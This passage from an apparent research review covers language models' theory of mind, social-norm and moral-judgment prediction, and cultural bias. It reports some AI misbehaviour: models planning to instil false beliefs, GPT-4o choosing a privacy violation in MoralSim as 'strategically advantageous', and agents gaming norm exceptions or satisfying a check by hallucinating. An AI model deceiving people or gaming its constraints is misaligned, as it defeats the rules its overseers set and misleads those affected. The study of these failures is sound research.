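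The researchers had language models play 100 rounds against an opponent that always made the same move. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 predicted that move correctly 96.8% of the time, but its own play had a regret of 0.97, about as bad as random play. Choosing the three moves equally often is the safest strategy against an unknown opponent, but it ignores what the player has learned about this one. When the researchers used the model's predictions to calculate the best reply, regret fell to 0.05. A simple program that learned from past moves had a regret of 0.08.

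These models date from 2023, but the calculation is still useful when an agent knows the payoffs, which it usually doesn't when working with people. The language model can predict the partner's move, and ordinary code can choose the reply.

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models in a simulated 3D home. The agents have access to different rooms, have different private information and can send only a few messages. For example, one agent puts a bowl on a table, and another has to confirm that it is there. If the second agent can't see the table, the first has to realise this and use a message to tell it. *EnactToM* includes only tasks that agents could complete when all of them had all the information, so failures are unlikely to have come from poor navigation.

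On the harder set of tasks, none of the seven models completed any task in all three attempts, although on average they correctly answered 45% of the questions about their partners' knowledge. Requiring three successes makes the models' performance look worse than it is. Gemini-Pro, for example, succeeded in 6.7% of single attempts. If its chance of success were the same on every task, it would succeed in all three attempts only about 0.03% of the time.

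The researchers had also built the hard tasks mostly by showing a task-writing program examples that current models had failed. On the standard set, the gap between reporting and acting depended on the model:

| Model | Tasks completed | Questions about partners answered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% |

Only o3 was clearly better at reporting what its partners knew than at completing tasks that depended on knowing this. Juneja and colleagues traced 93% of a sample of failures to causes such as withholding information that a partner needed or sending it to the wrong agent. In other settings, some failures may have causes unrelated to agents' beliefs. *ToMAS* (2026) warns that teams of agents also fail because of badly designed protocols or misused tools.

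In some tasks, newer models can plan and act to make others form particular beliefs. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests this skill. Success rates on its false-belief tasks, inferred from the reported differences between models, were about 80% for GPT-5, 47% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 34% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and zero for the older Claude 3.5 Haiku. The same skill could help an agent teach people or deceive them.

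### Working back from actions to beliefs

Folk psychology describes people in general, but an agent often has to deal with a particular person. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compares 20 models on predicting an individual's responses. The best accuracy was 32.4% when predicting from demographic details, 43.1% when predicting the next response in a sequence, and 49.0% when filling in missing responses. The two higher scores came on tasks that gave the models some of the person's own responses, though the tasks may differ in difficulty.

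Models can mispredict someone's actions even when they have a record of that person's behaviour. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models played against each other in simulated nuclear crises and predicted their opponent's next action each turn. On a scale where all-out nuclear war counts as 1,000, Claude's predictions in open-ended games were off by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 consistently expected less aggression than its opponents showed, and some predictions were badly wrong at decisive moments.

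*Inverse planning* is a systematic way to learn about people from what they do. Planning leads from beliefs and desires to an action. Inverse planning starts with the action and works out which beliefs and desires would have made it a sensible choice:

P(beliefs and desires given the action) ∝ P(action given the beliefs and desires) × P(beliefs and desires)

*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) uses a scenario small enough to work through. Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. Jason has beliefs about the contents and may dislike one of the fruits. Walking to the basket makes sense only if he thinks it contains a fruit he likes and the box doesn't. About 15% of the possible combinations of beliefs and desires meet this condition.

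Suppose all the combinations are equally likely and Jason makes the sensible choice 95% of the time. If he crosses the room, the probability that he had such a reason rises from 15% to

(0.15 × 0.95) / (0.15 × 0.95 + 0.85 × 0.05) = 77%

An observer who knew that Jason likes apples and dislikes oranges could also infer that he probably thinks the box contains only oranges.

Muchovej and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict Jason's choice for every combination. Its answers matched a rule-based model of human reasoning better than they matched simpler models that ignored beliefs, desires or distance. They then moved the problem to a film festival, where a film starting in 5 minutes replaced the nearby box and one starting in 90 minutes replaced the distant basket. The logic was the same, but GPT-4o's predictions in the two settings correlated at only 0.48. Its inferences about beliefs were fairly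 stable, correlating at 0.78, but those about desires correlated at just 0.18. When GPT-4o inferred mental states from actions, its conclusions were often inconsistent with its own predictions. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and newer ones may be more consistent.

Combining a language model with inverse planning removes the last of these inconsistencies. The language model reads a description of the scene, lists the relevant beliefs, desires and actions, and estimates how likely each action is given each combination of beliefs and desires. Ordinary code then calculates what Jason probably believes and wants from those estimates, so the conclusions about his mind always follow from the predictions about his behaviour. If the result is too uncertain, the system can add another variable, such as whether someone told Jason what was in the basket, and recalculate. Errors in the language model's estimates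 still affect the result, so with GPT-4o's predictions the system could reach one conclusion about Jason in the room and another about him at the festival.

### Learning the rules of a game from someone's advice

Giving advice is also an action, and it reveals what the adviser believes about the world. *Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025) describes a learning agent that uses this fact. The agent plays simple video games made of coloured squares without knowing the rules. A yellow square might be harmless or deadly, and winning might mean collecting every green square or avoiding them all.

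The agent keeps 20 candidate sets of rules, each written as a program that it can run. It rates them by

P(rules given experience and advice) ∝ P(experience given rules) × P(advice given rules) × P(rules)

To estimate the first term on the right, the agent replays its actions under the candidate rules 20 times and counts how often the observed events occur. To estimate the second, the program prompts Llama 3.1 70B with a description of the candidate rules and a request to advise a future player, then calculates the probability that the model would write the exact message the agent received. A message such as "avoid yellow at all cost!" is more likely from someone who believes that yellow squares kill. The last term favours simpler rules.

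The language model also suggests changes to the candidate rules that would fit the advice. The agent then plans with the best candidate, and its plan includes trying collisions for which the candidates predict different results. As in the reminder experiments, the prompt states a belief and the language model predicts what someone with that belief would write, so it never has to infer what the adviser believes.

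The researchers tested the agent and 120 people on ten games. Some played without advice, while others received a message from an earlier human player or from the agent. Human advice reduced the median number of attempts needed from 4 to 2.25 for people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the agent. When Llama 3.1 played the games directly, it never solved more than one of the four levels in any game, and advice didn't significantly help. The agent's success therefore depended on combining the language model with explicit rules and planning.

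The agent's messages were at least as helpful to people as human messages were, and more helpful to other copies of the agent. Human players sometimes wrote that a square was "like terminator" or described how confused they felt. Other people could use such remarks, but the agent couldn't represent them as rules.

In another experiment, ten agents played in turn, each with only two lives, and each left a message for the next. Performance improved over the generations in eight of the ten games, and in the other two the first agent had already mastered the game. One setback occurred in a game that could be won in two ways, where a message about one way could keep later agents from trying the other.

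The games suited this method unusually well. The researchers wrote the candidate rules in the same small programming language as the games, so the true rules were always among the candidates. For an agent in an office or a home, the true rules might not be among them.

About 11% of the human messages contained errors. In one game, a person and an agent who received a false warning about green blocks did not touch them for the first three episodes, while other players touched them about five times on average. A false warning is hard to correct because it discourages players from testing it.

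The formula contributes to the problem, because it assumes that the adviser believes the true rules. It has no place for a false belief, the very thing that theory-of-mind tests were designed to detect. Colas and colleagues suggest that future agents should judge how reliable advice is, and a simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a warning is 200 times as likely from someone who thinks green blocks are deadly as from someone who thinks they are harmless. If the adviser is certainly right, the warning multiplies the odds that the blocks are deadly by 200. If there is an 11% chance that the adviser has it the wrong way round, the figure is

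(0.89 × 200 + 0.11 × 1) / (0.89 × 1 + 0.11 × 200) ≈ 8

An agent that allowed for mistaken advisers would still be careful around green blocks at first, but it would need far less evidence to revise its beliefs about them.

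## Drawing on social norms and moral judgments

An agent can predict what people believe and want and still treat them badly. A delivery robot might correctly expect people in a queue to be annoyed if it pushes in, but do so anyway because its reward depends only on speed. Its designer could ask a language model about *social norms*, a group's shared expectations about what behaviour is appropriate in a situation. People often write about one another's conduct, so the model's training text contains plenty of evidence about these norms. But a question such as "Is it normal to do this?" has several possible meanings, and a good answer for one may be a bad answer for another.

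### What people do, what they approve of and what is right

A query about a norm may return a fact about what people do, a fact about what people in some group approve of, or a claim about what is right. Suppose a self-driving car queries a language model about driving slightly over the speed limit. The car needs to know how fast people drive so that it can join a busy road safely, and what speeds its passengers find acceptable so that it doesn't alarm them. Neither fact determines how fast it should drive past a school, because speeding there could endanger children even if most drivers do it and most people tolerate it.

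If the designer of a self-driving car mistakes common behaviour for approved behaviour, the car will copy bad habits. If the designer assumes that people do what they approve of, the car will predict that other drivers will keep to the speed limit. Treating a group's approval as proof that something is right gives the agent that group's prejudices. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) gives smoking in enclosed spaces as an example of a harmful practice that was once normal in much of the world.

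People also blur the distinction between what others do and what others should do. Jiang and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to say others should avoid an action if they believe most people do avoid it. Because people don't always do what they say, text is probably better evidence of what they approve of than of what they do.

### Predicting approval within one society

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models predict which everyday behaviours Americans consider appropriate. They combined 37 behaviours, such as laughing, kissing and reading, with 15 situations, such as a job interview, a bus and a church, to make 555 scenarios. The study also had 555 participants, who each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).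 The researchers then asked GPT-4.5 five times to estimate the average rating Americans would give each scenario, and averaged its answers.

GPT-4.5's estimates differed from the true averages by 0.68 points on average, a smaller error than any participant's. Participants could give only whole numbers, so rounding the models' estimates makes the comparison fairer. With rounding, GPT-4.5 did better than 99.6% of participants, Gemini 2.5 Pro better than 98.7%, GPT-5 better than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 better than 96.0%.

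However, the models predicted the average rating, while the participants gave their own ratings. If half of a group rates something 3 and the other half rates it 7, the average is 5, and everyone is two points away from it even if they all know exactly how opinion is divided. Strimling and colleagues argue that the comparison is still meaningful because people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting what they think the shared standard is. They also suggest asking people to predict the average, which would settle whether the models know the norms better than people do.

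An average rating of 5 may mean that everybody finds the behaviour slightly awkward, or that half the people in the room will be offended. To avoid giving offence, an agent should consider how opinions are spread as well as their average.

Although the models were accurate overall, some of their errors were large:

| Scenario | People's average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
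|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in class | 7.89 | 5.29 | 7.70 | 2.15 | 3.03 |
| Reading in church | 6.43 | 2.73 | 8.05 | 2.35 | 4.92 |
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | 3.02 | 8.85 | 7.85 | 8.42 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | 7.41 | 7.53 | 6.75 | 6.11 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | 1.27 | 1.92 | 1.25 | 1.04 |

A classroom assistant that relied on Claude Sonnet 4's estimate might interrupt a pupil for reading. Strimling and colleagues suggest that participants imagined people in church reading hymns or scripture, while most of the models treated reading there as a distraction. They also suggest that films and novels make kissing in cinemas seem more acceptable than people sitting nearby find it.

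The models' errors were correlated at 0.29 to 0.60, so a second model will often repeat the first one's mistake. These correlations are weaker than the one Zou and Liu found for statistical priors, and GPT-5 erred in the opposite direction from the other models on reading in church. Disagreement between models could therefore warn of an error, but all four models erred in the same direction on both kinds of behaviour at the movies.

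GPT-5's estimates correlated most strongly with the human averages, explaining 91% of their variation compared with 89% for GPT-4.5, but they were further from the exact values. GPT-5 therefore suits an agent that only has to choose the more acceptable of two actions. An agent that rejects every action below a fixed score needs accurate values, so its designer could adjust the scale using a few scenarios with known ratings. These results all concern one country, and the next section covers others.

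### Delphi and its critics

General language models were much worse at this kind of judgment in 2021, so Jiang and colleagues trained a specialised model called Delphi. They combined existing datasets into the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments by paid online workers about everyday situations. They then trained an 11-billion-parameter model, which had already learned to answer common-sense questions, to predict those judgments. A user could enter a phrase and get a short verdict. Delphi classed "killing a bear" as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong.

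Delphi matched the workers' judgments on 92.8% of new examples from the Norm Bank, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3. The later paper *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports 79.5% for GPT-4. Some of Delphi's advantage probably came from learning how this dataset was labelled. GPT-3 rose to 82.8% when its prompt included worked examples, and Delphi reached 86.9% after training on a thousandth of the data.

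Small changes in wording could lead Delphi to give absurd answers. It labelled practising the drums acceptable at 12:00 and 12:15 but rude at 12:30. It labelled genocide wrong, but okay "if it creates jobs". Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that it labelled spending $15 billion on one's children's Christmas presents wasteful, but not $15 million. After the public demonstration opened in October 2021, visitors soon got it to produce racist and sexist verdicts, and its website carried a disclaimer within days.

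The wording of a query could also change which kind of norm the answer described. Jiang and colleagues paired 38 human rights with 213 social groups. Delphi disagreed 1.3% of the time when a right was stated as a present fact, as in "poor people have the right to own property", and 0.2% of the time when the wording was "should have the right". The researchers think the first wording led Delphi to reflect the inequality that exists in the world today. Further training on judgments about social groups roughly halved the 1.3% disagreement rate.

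Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, object both to Delphi's errors and to the project itself. Delphi's outputs included medical advice, that drinking soy milk is "bad" for someone with a soy allergy, and a religious rule, that Mormons should not drink coffee. The workers who produced the data were mostly white and lived in the United States, and much of the source text came from the forum Reddit. But Talat and colleagues would object even if the data were representative, because an output such as "It's wrong" is a claim about how people ought to behave, whatever the program's designers intended. An average of current opinions is also a poor substitute for ethics, because moral views develop through debate and dissent. For example, a program trained on majority opinion before a successful reform would have produced judgments against the reformers.

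In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues reply that one can describe moral opinions without endorsing them. The World Values Survey has reported people's moral views since 1981, and its results aren't treated as instructions. Treating Delphi's output as instructions would require further arguments, which Jiang and colleagues say they don't offer. Talat and colleagues had also argued that conflicting judgments can't produce a consistent moral guide. Jiang and colleagues answer that moral philosophy usually starts from conflicting intuitions. They draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to look for patterns in many people's judgments and later added that principles of justice must be able to correct those patterns. Delphi does only the first half, finding the patterns, and Jiang and colleagues recommend constraining it with principles such as human rights.

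The comparison with a survey fits the Norm Bank better than Delphi's verdicts, because a verdict such as "It's wrong" leaves out who answered and how their opinions were divided. A designer can recover some of this information by naming the group in the query and asking for an average, as Strimling and colleagues did. But Talat and colleagues' objection is stronger when an agent acts on the answer, because the agent is then using a description of people's opinions as a rule.

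### GALAD: filtering an agent's choices

Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) used Delphi in this way in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*. Their agent, GALAD, plays text adventure games from the Jiminy Cricket benchmark, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021. The benchmark has 25 games, with labels for thousands of good and bad actions. Behaving well in these games often conflicts with scoring points. In *Zork*, for instance, the player earns points by breaking into a house and stealing things.

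A player can type around 100 trillion different commands at each step of *Zork*, and running Delphi at every step of training would cost too much. Ammanabrolu and colleagues therefore used it only in advance. They collected records of people and expert programs playing other games, each consisting of a situation and the action the player took. Delphi estimated the probability that each action was good, neutral or bad. The researchers then trained a *generator*, a language model with only 117 million parameters, to predict the player's action from the situation. Each example counted in proportion to

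weight = 1 − P(bad)

An action with P(bad) = 0.1 has a weight of 0.9, and one with P(bad) = 0.9 has a weight of 0.1, so the generator learns nine times as much from the first as from the second.

During play, the generator proposes a handful of actions, and a separate learner chooses the one it predicts will earn the most points in the long run. The learner optimises only the game's reward. Delphi influences its behaviour by making the generator less likely to propose bad actions.

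A simple case shows how mild this filter is. Suppose that 80% of recorded players in some situation steal a lamp, with P(bad) = 0.9, and 20% leave it, with P(bad) = 0.1. An ideal generator would propose stealing it with probability

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 31%

If the generator proposes several actions, they will often include stealing, and the learner will choose it if it earns points. If every recorded player steals the lamp, the weights don't change what an ideal generator proposes, because it has no alternative to learn from.

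Ammanabrolu and colleagues compared GALAD with earlier agents and with versions that applied moral judgments during play. *Policy shaping* directly changes the agent's preferences among actions. Reward shaping, used earlier in the island experiment, here subtracts from the reward when an action seems bad.

| Agent | Harm score | Share of maximum game score | Harm per unit of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
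| No moral judgments (CALM) | 2.35 | 3.48% | 0.68 |
| Earlier agent with policy shaping (CMPS) | 1.48 | 3.39% | 0.44 |
| CMPS with more training text | 2.16 | 3.62% | 0.60 |
| GALAD | 1.26 | 3.76% | 0.33 |
| GALAD with policy shaping | 1.33 | 3.54% | 0.38 |
| GALAD with reward shaping | 1.53 | 2.45% | 0.63 |
| GALAD with policy shaping from the benchmark's own labels | 0.45 | 3.52% | 0.13 |

The paper reports 25% less harmful behaviour and 4% better task performance than the best earlier agents. The 25% is the drop in harm per unit of progress, from 0.44 to 0.33. The harm score itself fell by about 15%. The 4% is the rise from 3.62% to 3.76% of the maximum game score, and no agent got far into the games.

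Reward shaping did worst among the versions of GALAD in the table. Ammanabrolu and colleagues argue that an agent learns more easily when it has one objective and a filtered list of actions than when it has to balance points against morality throughout training. The comparison isn't quite fair, because both kinds of shaping used a smaller and probably less accurate version of Delphi. When the judgments came from the benchmark's own labels, policy shaping cut the harm score to 0.45 with little loss of progress. Better judgments would therefore have helped a great deal, at least by the benchmark's standard.

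That standard is uncertain. The benchmark's creators labelled the games' source code without considering what had happened earlier in the story, so breaking into a house is always labelled bad. Ammanabrolu and colleagues showed workers 210 labelled moments, each with the 15 turns before it. The workers agreed with the good-or-bad label 67% of the time. They matched the full label, which also records who is affected and how severely, only 24% of the time, so the researchers left severity out of the harm score. Because workers disagreed with about a third of the good-or-bad labels, a 15% reduction is weak evidence that people would find GALAD's behaviour better. The fall to 0.45 mainly shows that an agent can follow the labels when given them.

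### When the payoff pulls the other way

GALAD uses separate programs for norms and for pursuing reward, but in an agent built on a language model, the same parameters handle both. Such an agent may not follow a norm even if the model has learned it. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) tests this with MoralSim, a set of repeated games in which the moral choice costs the player money.

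In one game, two companies that develop language models compete for 100 new users. Each can train its model on data that respects users' privacy or on data that violates it. If both respect privacy, they get 50 users each. If only one violates it, that company gets 75 and the other gets 25. If both violate it, they get only 30 each because of the scandal. Each company gets more users by violating privacy, whatever the other does (75 instead of 50, or 30 instead of 25), but both get more if neither violates it than if both do. Economists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

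Backmann and colleagues also used a *public goods game*, in which players decide how much to pay into a shared fund. The program multiplies the total and divides it equally among them. With two players and a multiplier of 1.5, for example, each unit paid in returns 0.75 to each player, so the contributor loses 0.25 while the pair gains 0.5. Besides privacy, the stories involved an environmentally harmful household cleaner and a contract to report earnings truthfully. A neutral version had the same payoffs without a moral story. The table shows how often some of the nine models cooperated, counting partial contributions in proportion to their size.

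| Model | Neutral version | Moral stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 7.9% |

The moral stories made every model more cooperative, but no model followed the norms consistently. All the models cooperated less when a low payoff could end the game early, and less in the prisoner's dilemma than in the public goods game. In one privacy game, GPT-4o chose the violation and described it as "strategically advantageous". The researchers reworded the prompts for two of the models, which changed cooperation by only about two percentage points on average, so the failures don't seem to depend on the exact wording.

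MoralSim doesn't record what the models consider right beforehand, so it can't measure how often a model breaks a norm it has just endorsed. But the prompts describe one option as violating privacy or breaking a signed agreement, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation. A perfect score may also be an unreasonable standard, because half of the opponents in these results never cooperated, and many people would feel entitled to stop honouring a contract with a partner who breaks it every month. That excuse is weaker in the other two games, where the victims are users or the environment, yet most models behaved better in the contract game. These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may behave differently.

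So a designer shouldn't assume that an agent will act on a norm just because it can describe it. SimpleToM found a similar gap between identifying a belief and using it, which a reminder often narrowed. Here the prompt already included the reminder, and following it had a downside.

### Norms as explicit constraints

One response is to move the norms from the agent's general knowledge into a separate part of the system that checks its behaviour. Alcaraz (2026) designs such an agent, π-NoCCHIO, in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*. The agent learns its task by trial and error, supervised by adviser programs that represent interested parties such as the user, the manufacturer and the law.

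The advisers exchange arguments about whether a norm applies in the present situation. For instance, a rule against speeding might not apply if a passenger is seriously ill, but apply again if the road is also icy. People can read the arguments to see why the rule did or didn't apply, which they can't do with a single score like Delphi's. Writing out every exception by hand would take far too long, so Alcaraz also develops an algorithm that extracts the arguments from data. A language model could also suggest arguments, since people often discuss when it is all right to break a rule, but someone would have to check its suggestions.

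Agents can exploit explicit exceptions to norms. Alcaraz calls it *norm avoidance* when an agent games its norms. For example, a taxi that may speed only with a sick passenger could learn to pick up sick passengers whenever it is late. It would always comply with the rule but still defeat its purpose, much as Motif's agent satisfied the check for the oracle by hallucinating. The thesis proposes ways to reduce this behaviour during training.

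### Giving reasons for an action

A constraint can block an action, but people often also want to know why an agent acted as it did. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) examines a robot that has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People may be standing on the bridge, and others may have fallen into the water below. Sometimes the robot can't reach a drowning person quickly without risking knocking someone off the bridge.

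A robot that uses rewards chooses the action with the highest expected total. Suppose that rushing across saves the drowning person 90% of the time but knocks the other person in 30% of the time, while waiting saves the drowning person 50% of the time and endangers nobody else. If a rescue earns 10 points and knocking someone in loses 10, rushing is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 6 points and waiting is worth 5, so the robot rushes. If the penalty is 15, rushing is worth 4.5 points and the robot waits. These numbers are invented, and a designer's would largely be invented too, but the robot's choice between two people's lives depends on them.

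Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, argue that such a robot can't justify what it does. It can only explain that "it maximized the reward", which doesn't show that the action was right. A single reward also merges considerations that people keep separate, so a total of 6 points doesn't show which reasons were outweighed. Someone who misses a promised dinner with a friend to save a drowning child does the right thing but still owes the friend an apology, because the promise remains a reason even when a stronger one outweighs it.

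Knoks and Slavkovik discuss an agent that researchers trained to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts, using a reward learned from demonstrations of the desired behaviour. The learned reward mixed game points with the penalty for eating ghosts, so they conclude that it provides no separate moral standard for judging a move. They prefer systems with a separate reward for each value, though they criticise one that always ranks the values in the same order. Saving a child's life matters more than keeping a promise to have dinner, but in other situations keeping a promise may matter more than someone's welfare.

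People who deliberately design a reward can justify it themselves, for example by explaining why they set the penalty at 15. They are less able to do so when the numbers come from a model like Delphi, because nobody chose the numbers individually and the judgments behind them came without reasons.

Dargasz builds the reasons into the agent. The agent's reasoning unit stores rules that link a fact to a duty, such as "someone is in the water, so rescue them" and "someone is on the bridge, so don't push them off", and an order of priority for when the rules conflict. Other parts of the program carry out the duties. A safety filter can block moves that might push someone in, and a separately trained network handles rescues. When there are no duties, the robot continues its delivery.

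The agent learns its rules from a judge's corrections. If it passes a drowning person, the judge tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the agent adds the rule. If it puts the wrong duty first, the judge corrects the priority. In early tests, a prototype learned rules this way and acted on them. Its judge was a simple program, although Dargasz intends the role for people with a stake in the system.

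Dargasz argues that this design avoids committing the agent to a disputed ethical theory. Rewards suit theories that judge actions by their consequences, while fixed rules suit theories based on duties. The prototype still resembles a set of fixed rules in that it puts the same duty first in every conflict. If rescue has priority, the robot will rush across the bridge even when the rescue will probably fail and the person in its way will almost certainly fall in. The reward calculation did take those probabilities into account.

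## Checking whose norms the model reports

A model that predicts Americans' ratings of everyday behaviour well may do much worse for Algeria or Japan. The culture in a language model is a mixture, to which people who write a lot online, especially in English, contribute the most. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) cites a United Nations estimate that about 3.6 billion people, almost half the world's population, had no internet access. Developers change the mixture in later training, when they adjust the model to suit the people who rate its answers and the company's idea of what is harmful. Societies disagree about what is offensive, so even a model that avoids offence does so by particular people's standards.

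### The Western default

Atari and colleagues asked a GPT model questions from the World Values Survey, sampled 1,000 answers to each, and compared them with answers from 94,278 people in 65 nations. The model answered most like people in the United States and Uruguay and least like people in Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Across the 49 nations with the necessary data, the more a nation differed culturally from the United States, the less the model's answers resembled its people's, with a correlation of −0.70. Psychologists use the term WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) for the populations the model most resembled.

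The pattern extended to ways of thinking. Asked which two of "shampoo", "hair" and "beard" belong together, a person can pair hair with beard because they are the same kind of thing, or hair with shampoo because people use one on the other. WEIRD populations favour the first kind of pairing, and the model chose it about as often as people in the Netherlands and Finland do. When asked how an average person might complete the sentence "I am…", the model mostly listed personal traits, as WEIRD people do, whereas people in much of the world would mention family and social roles. An agent that asks the model what people want may therefore get an answer that describes a minority of them.

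The developer's nationality is a poor guide to a model's norms. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) asked twelve models ten survey questions and placed the answers on a two-dimensional map of national values. The ten models that answered enough questions to be placed, including four from Chinese developers, were all on the self-expression side, where most Western countries are. AceGPT, a model further trained on Arabic text, could not be placed because it refused to answer a question about national pride. All the prompts were in English, so the Chinese models might give different answers in Chinese.

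### One model, many perspectives

Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, argue against treating a model as an individual with one set of values. The training text comes from countless people and communities, and each prompt draws out some of their perspectives more than others. The word "superposition" comes from quantum physics, where a particle can be in several states until someone measures it. Colas, who led the 2022 proposal, is a co-author.

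The researchers gave ChatGPT two standard questionnaires about values, and varied the context in ways that had nothing to do with values. In one experiment, the questions followed a short conversation about chess, history, poetry, grammar or jokes. In another, they appeared as computer code or a configuration file. Both changes significantly shifted the scores for every value on both questionnaires. For example, a conversation about jokes led to higher scores for indulgence than one about grammar, and questions in C++ code led to lower scores for benevolence than questions in a chat. An encyclopaedia paragraph about a genre of music also shifted most of the scores.

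An agent built on a language model often has a prompt full of code, logs and earlier conversation. A designer who tests the model's norms in an empty chat may therefore be testing a different perspective from the one the agent will act on.

Later models have the same problem. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 opinion questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for an option's number instead of its text, often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data. Telling the models to answer as people from a particular country did not fix this. With an ordinary prompt, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from one another. With a prompt optimised on real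 survey answers, the ratio was still 1.94, so on this test people in another country were a better guide to a country's opinions than the model was.

A missing option can also create an apparent bias. An earlier study concluded that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues found a ranking again when they forced the model to favour one of two countries, but once they added a "no preference" option, the model chose it in every comparison among the 11 countries. They attribute the ranking to the question format. The forced answers could still matter for a robot that has to decide whom to help first, since it may not have a "no preference" option.

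Nguyen and Ahmad compare such instability with the differences researchers want to measure:

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeats + spread across rewordings) / spread between models

The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 combinations of model and question (42%). Changing the prompt from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model 2.4 units on the map, a distance comparable to the gap between some countries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about whether homosexuality is justifiable in 25 of 29 rewordings. The ratio's "signal" is only the difference between models, so the ratio is also high when the models resemble one another. A high ratio means that a model's exact position is unreliable, but the Western lean can still be real, and studies with different models have repeatedly found it.

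### Ninety societies

An agent can ask a model about the norms of a named society, and researchers can compare the answer with what people there think. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) reports such a comparison, using the Global Study of Everyday Norms. In that survey, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios (15 behaviours in each of 10 situations) on a scale from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate). Four models each estimated the average rating for every scenario in every society five times.

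For a single scenario, such as arguing at a party, a model can be wrong about how much the 90 societies differ and about which are more tolerant. The table gives results for both, averaged over the scenarios. The last column shows how well each model ranked the 150 scenarios within one society.

| Model | Size of differences between societies, compared with the survey | Correlation with the survey across societies | Correlation within a society |
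|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 | 0.87 |

The models were good at judging which behaviours are more acceptable than others, but poor at judging in which societies a given behaviour is more acceptable. They also made societies look too similar, an error called *compression of cultural differences*. Within each society, however, they exaggerated the differences between scenarios by a third or more, so the compression isn't due to a general caution with numbers. Correcting for sampling noise changes little, raising the models' differences between societies to between 47% and 54% of the measured size and the correlations to between 0.26 and 0.40.

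The survey has its own weakness, since about 70% of the respondents in a typical society were students. But students' averages were almost identical to those of all respondents, and asking GPT-5 specifically about university students barely improved its accuracy.

Accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. GPT-5's correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking, which most robots will have to deal with far more often than kissing. The models did best on behaviours that respondents tended to call vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences over vulgarity, but this is tentative because the study covered only 15 behaviours.

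The main prompts were in English. When the researchers used local languages for 16 societies and 30 scenarios, the average correlations rose by 0.04 to 0.12. The new prompts also removed between 22% and 69% of the compression, but the larger differences weren't always more accurate. Algeria and Saudi Arabia are a particularly clear test because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. The researchers measured how much of the surveyed differences between the two countries each model recovered, where 1 means all and 0 means none. The models scored between −0.02 and 0.10 in English and between −0.19 and 0.06 in Arabic, so an agent would learn practically nothing from them about how to behave differently in the two countries.

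The researchers also left out the society's name. In three models, the ratings were then closest to the model's own estimates for the United States. In Claude Opus 4.6, Australia was slightly closer and the United States came second. But these default ratings weren't especially close to what Americans had said. When the researchers ranked the 90 societies' survey averages by closeness to each model's default, the United States came between 4th and 24th. An agent that doesn't name a society therefore tends to get the model's estimate of American norms.

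The mixture also covers different periods. For 26 societies with an earlier survey, the models estimated how norms had changed over twenty years. They got the direction of change right for 46% to 65% of the scenarios. Only Gemini did better than always guessing that a behaviour had become more acceptable, which would have been right 56% of the time.

### Why stretching the differences makes them worse

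If a model reports differences between societies at half their true size, doubling them won't correct them when the correlation is only 0.27. Most of the reported variation is then error, and doubling the differences doubles the error too. Doubling would work if the model had the societies in the right order.

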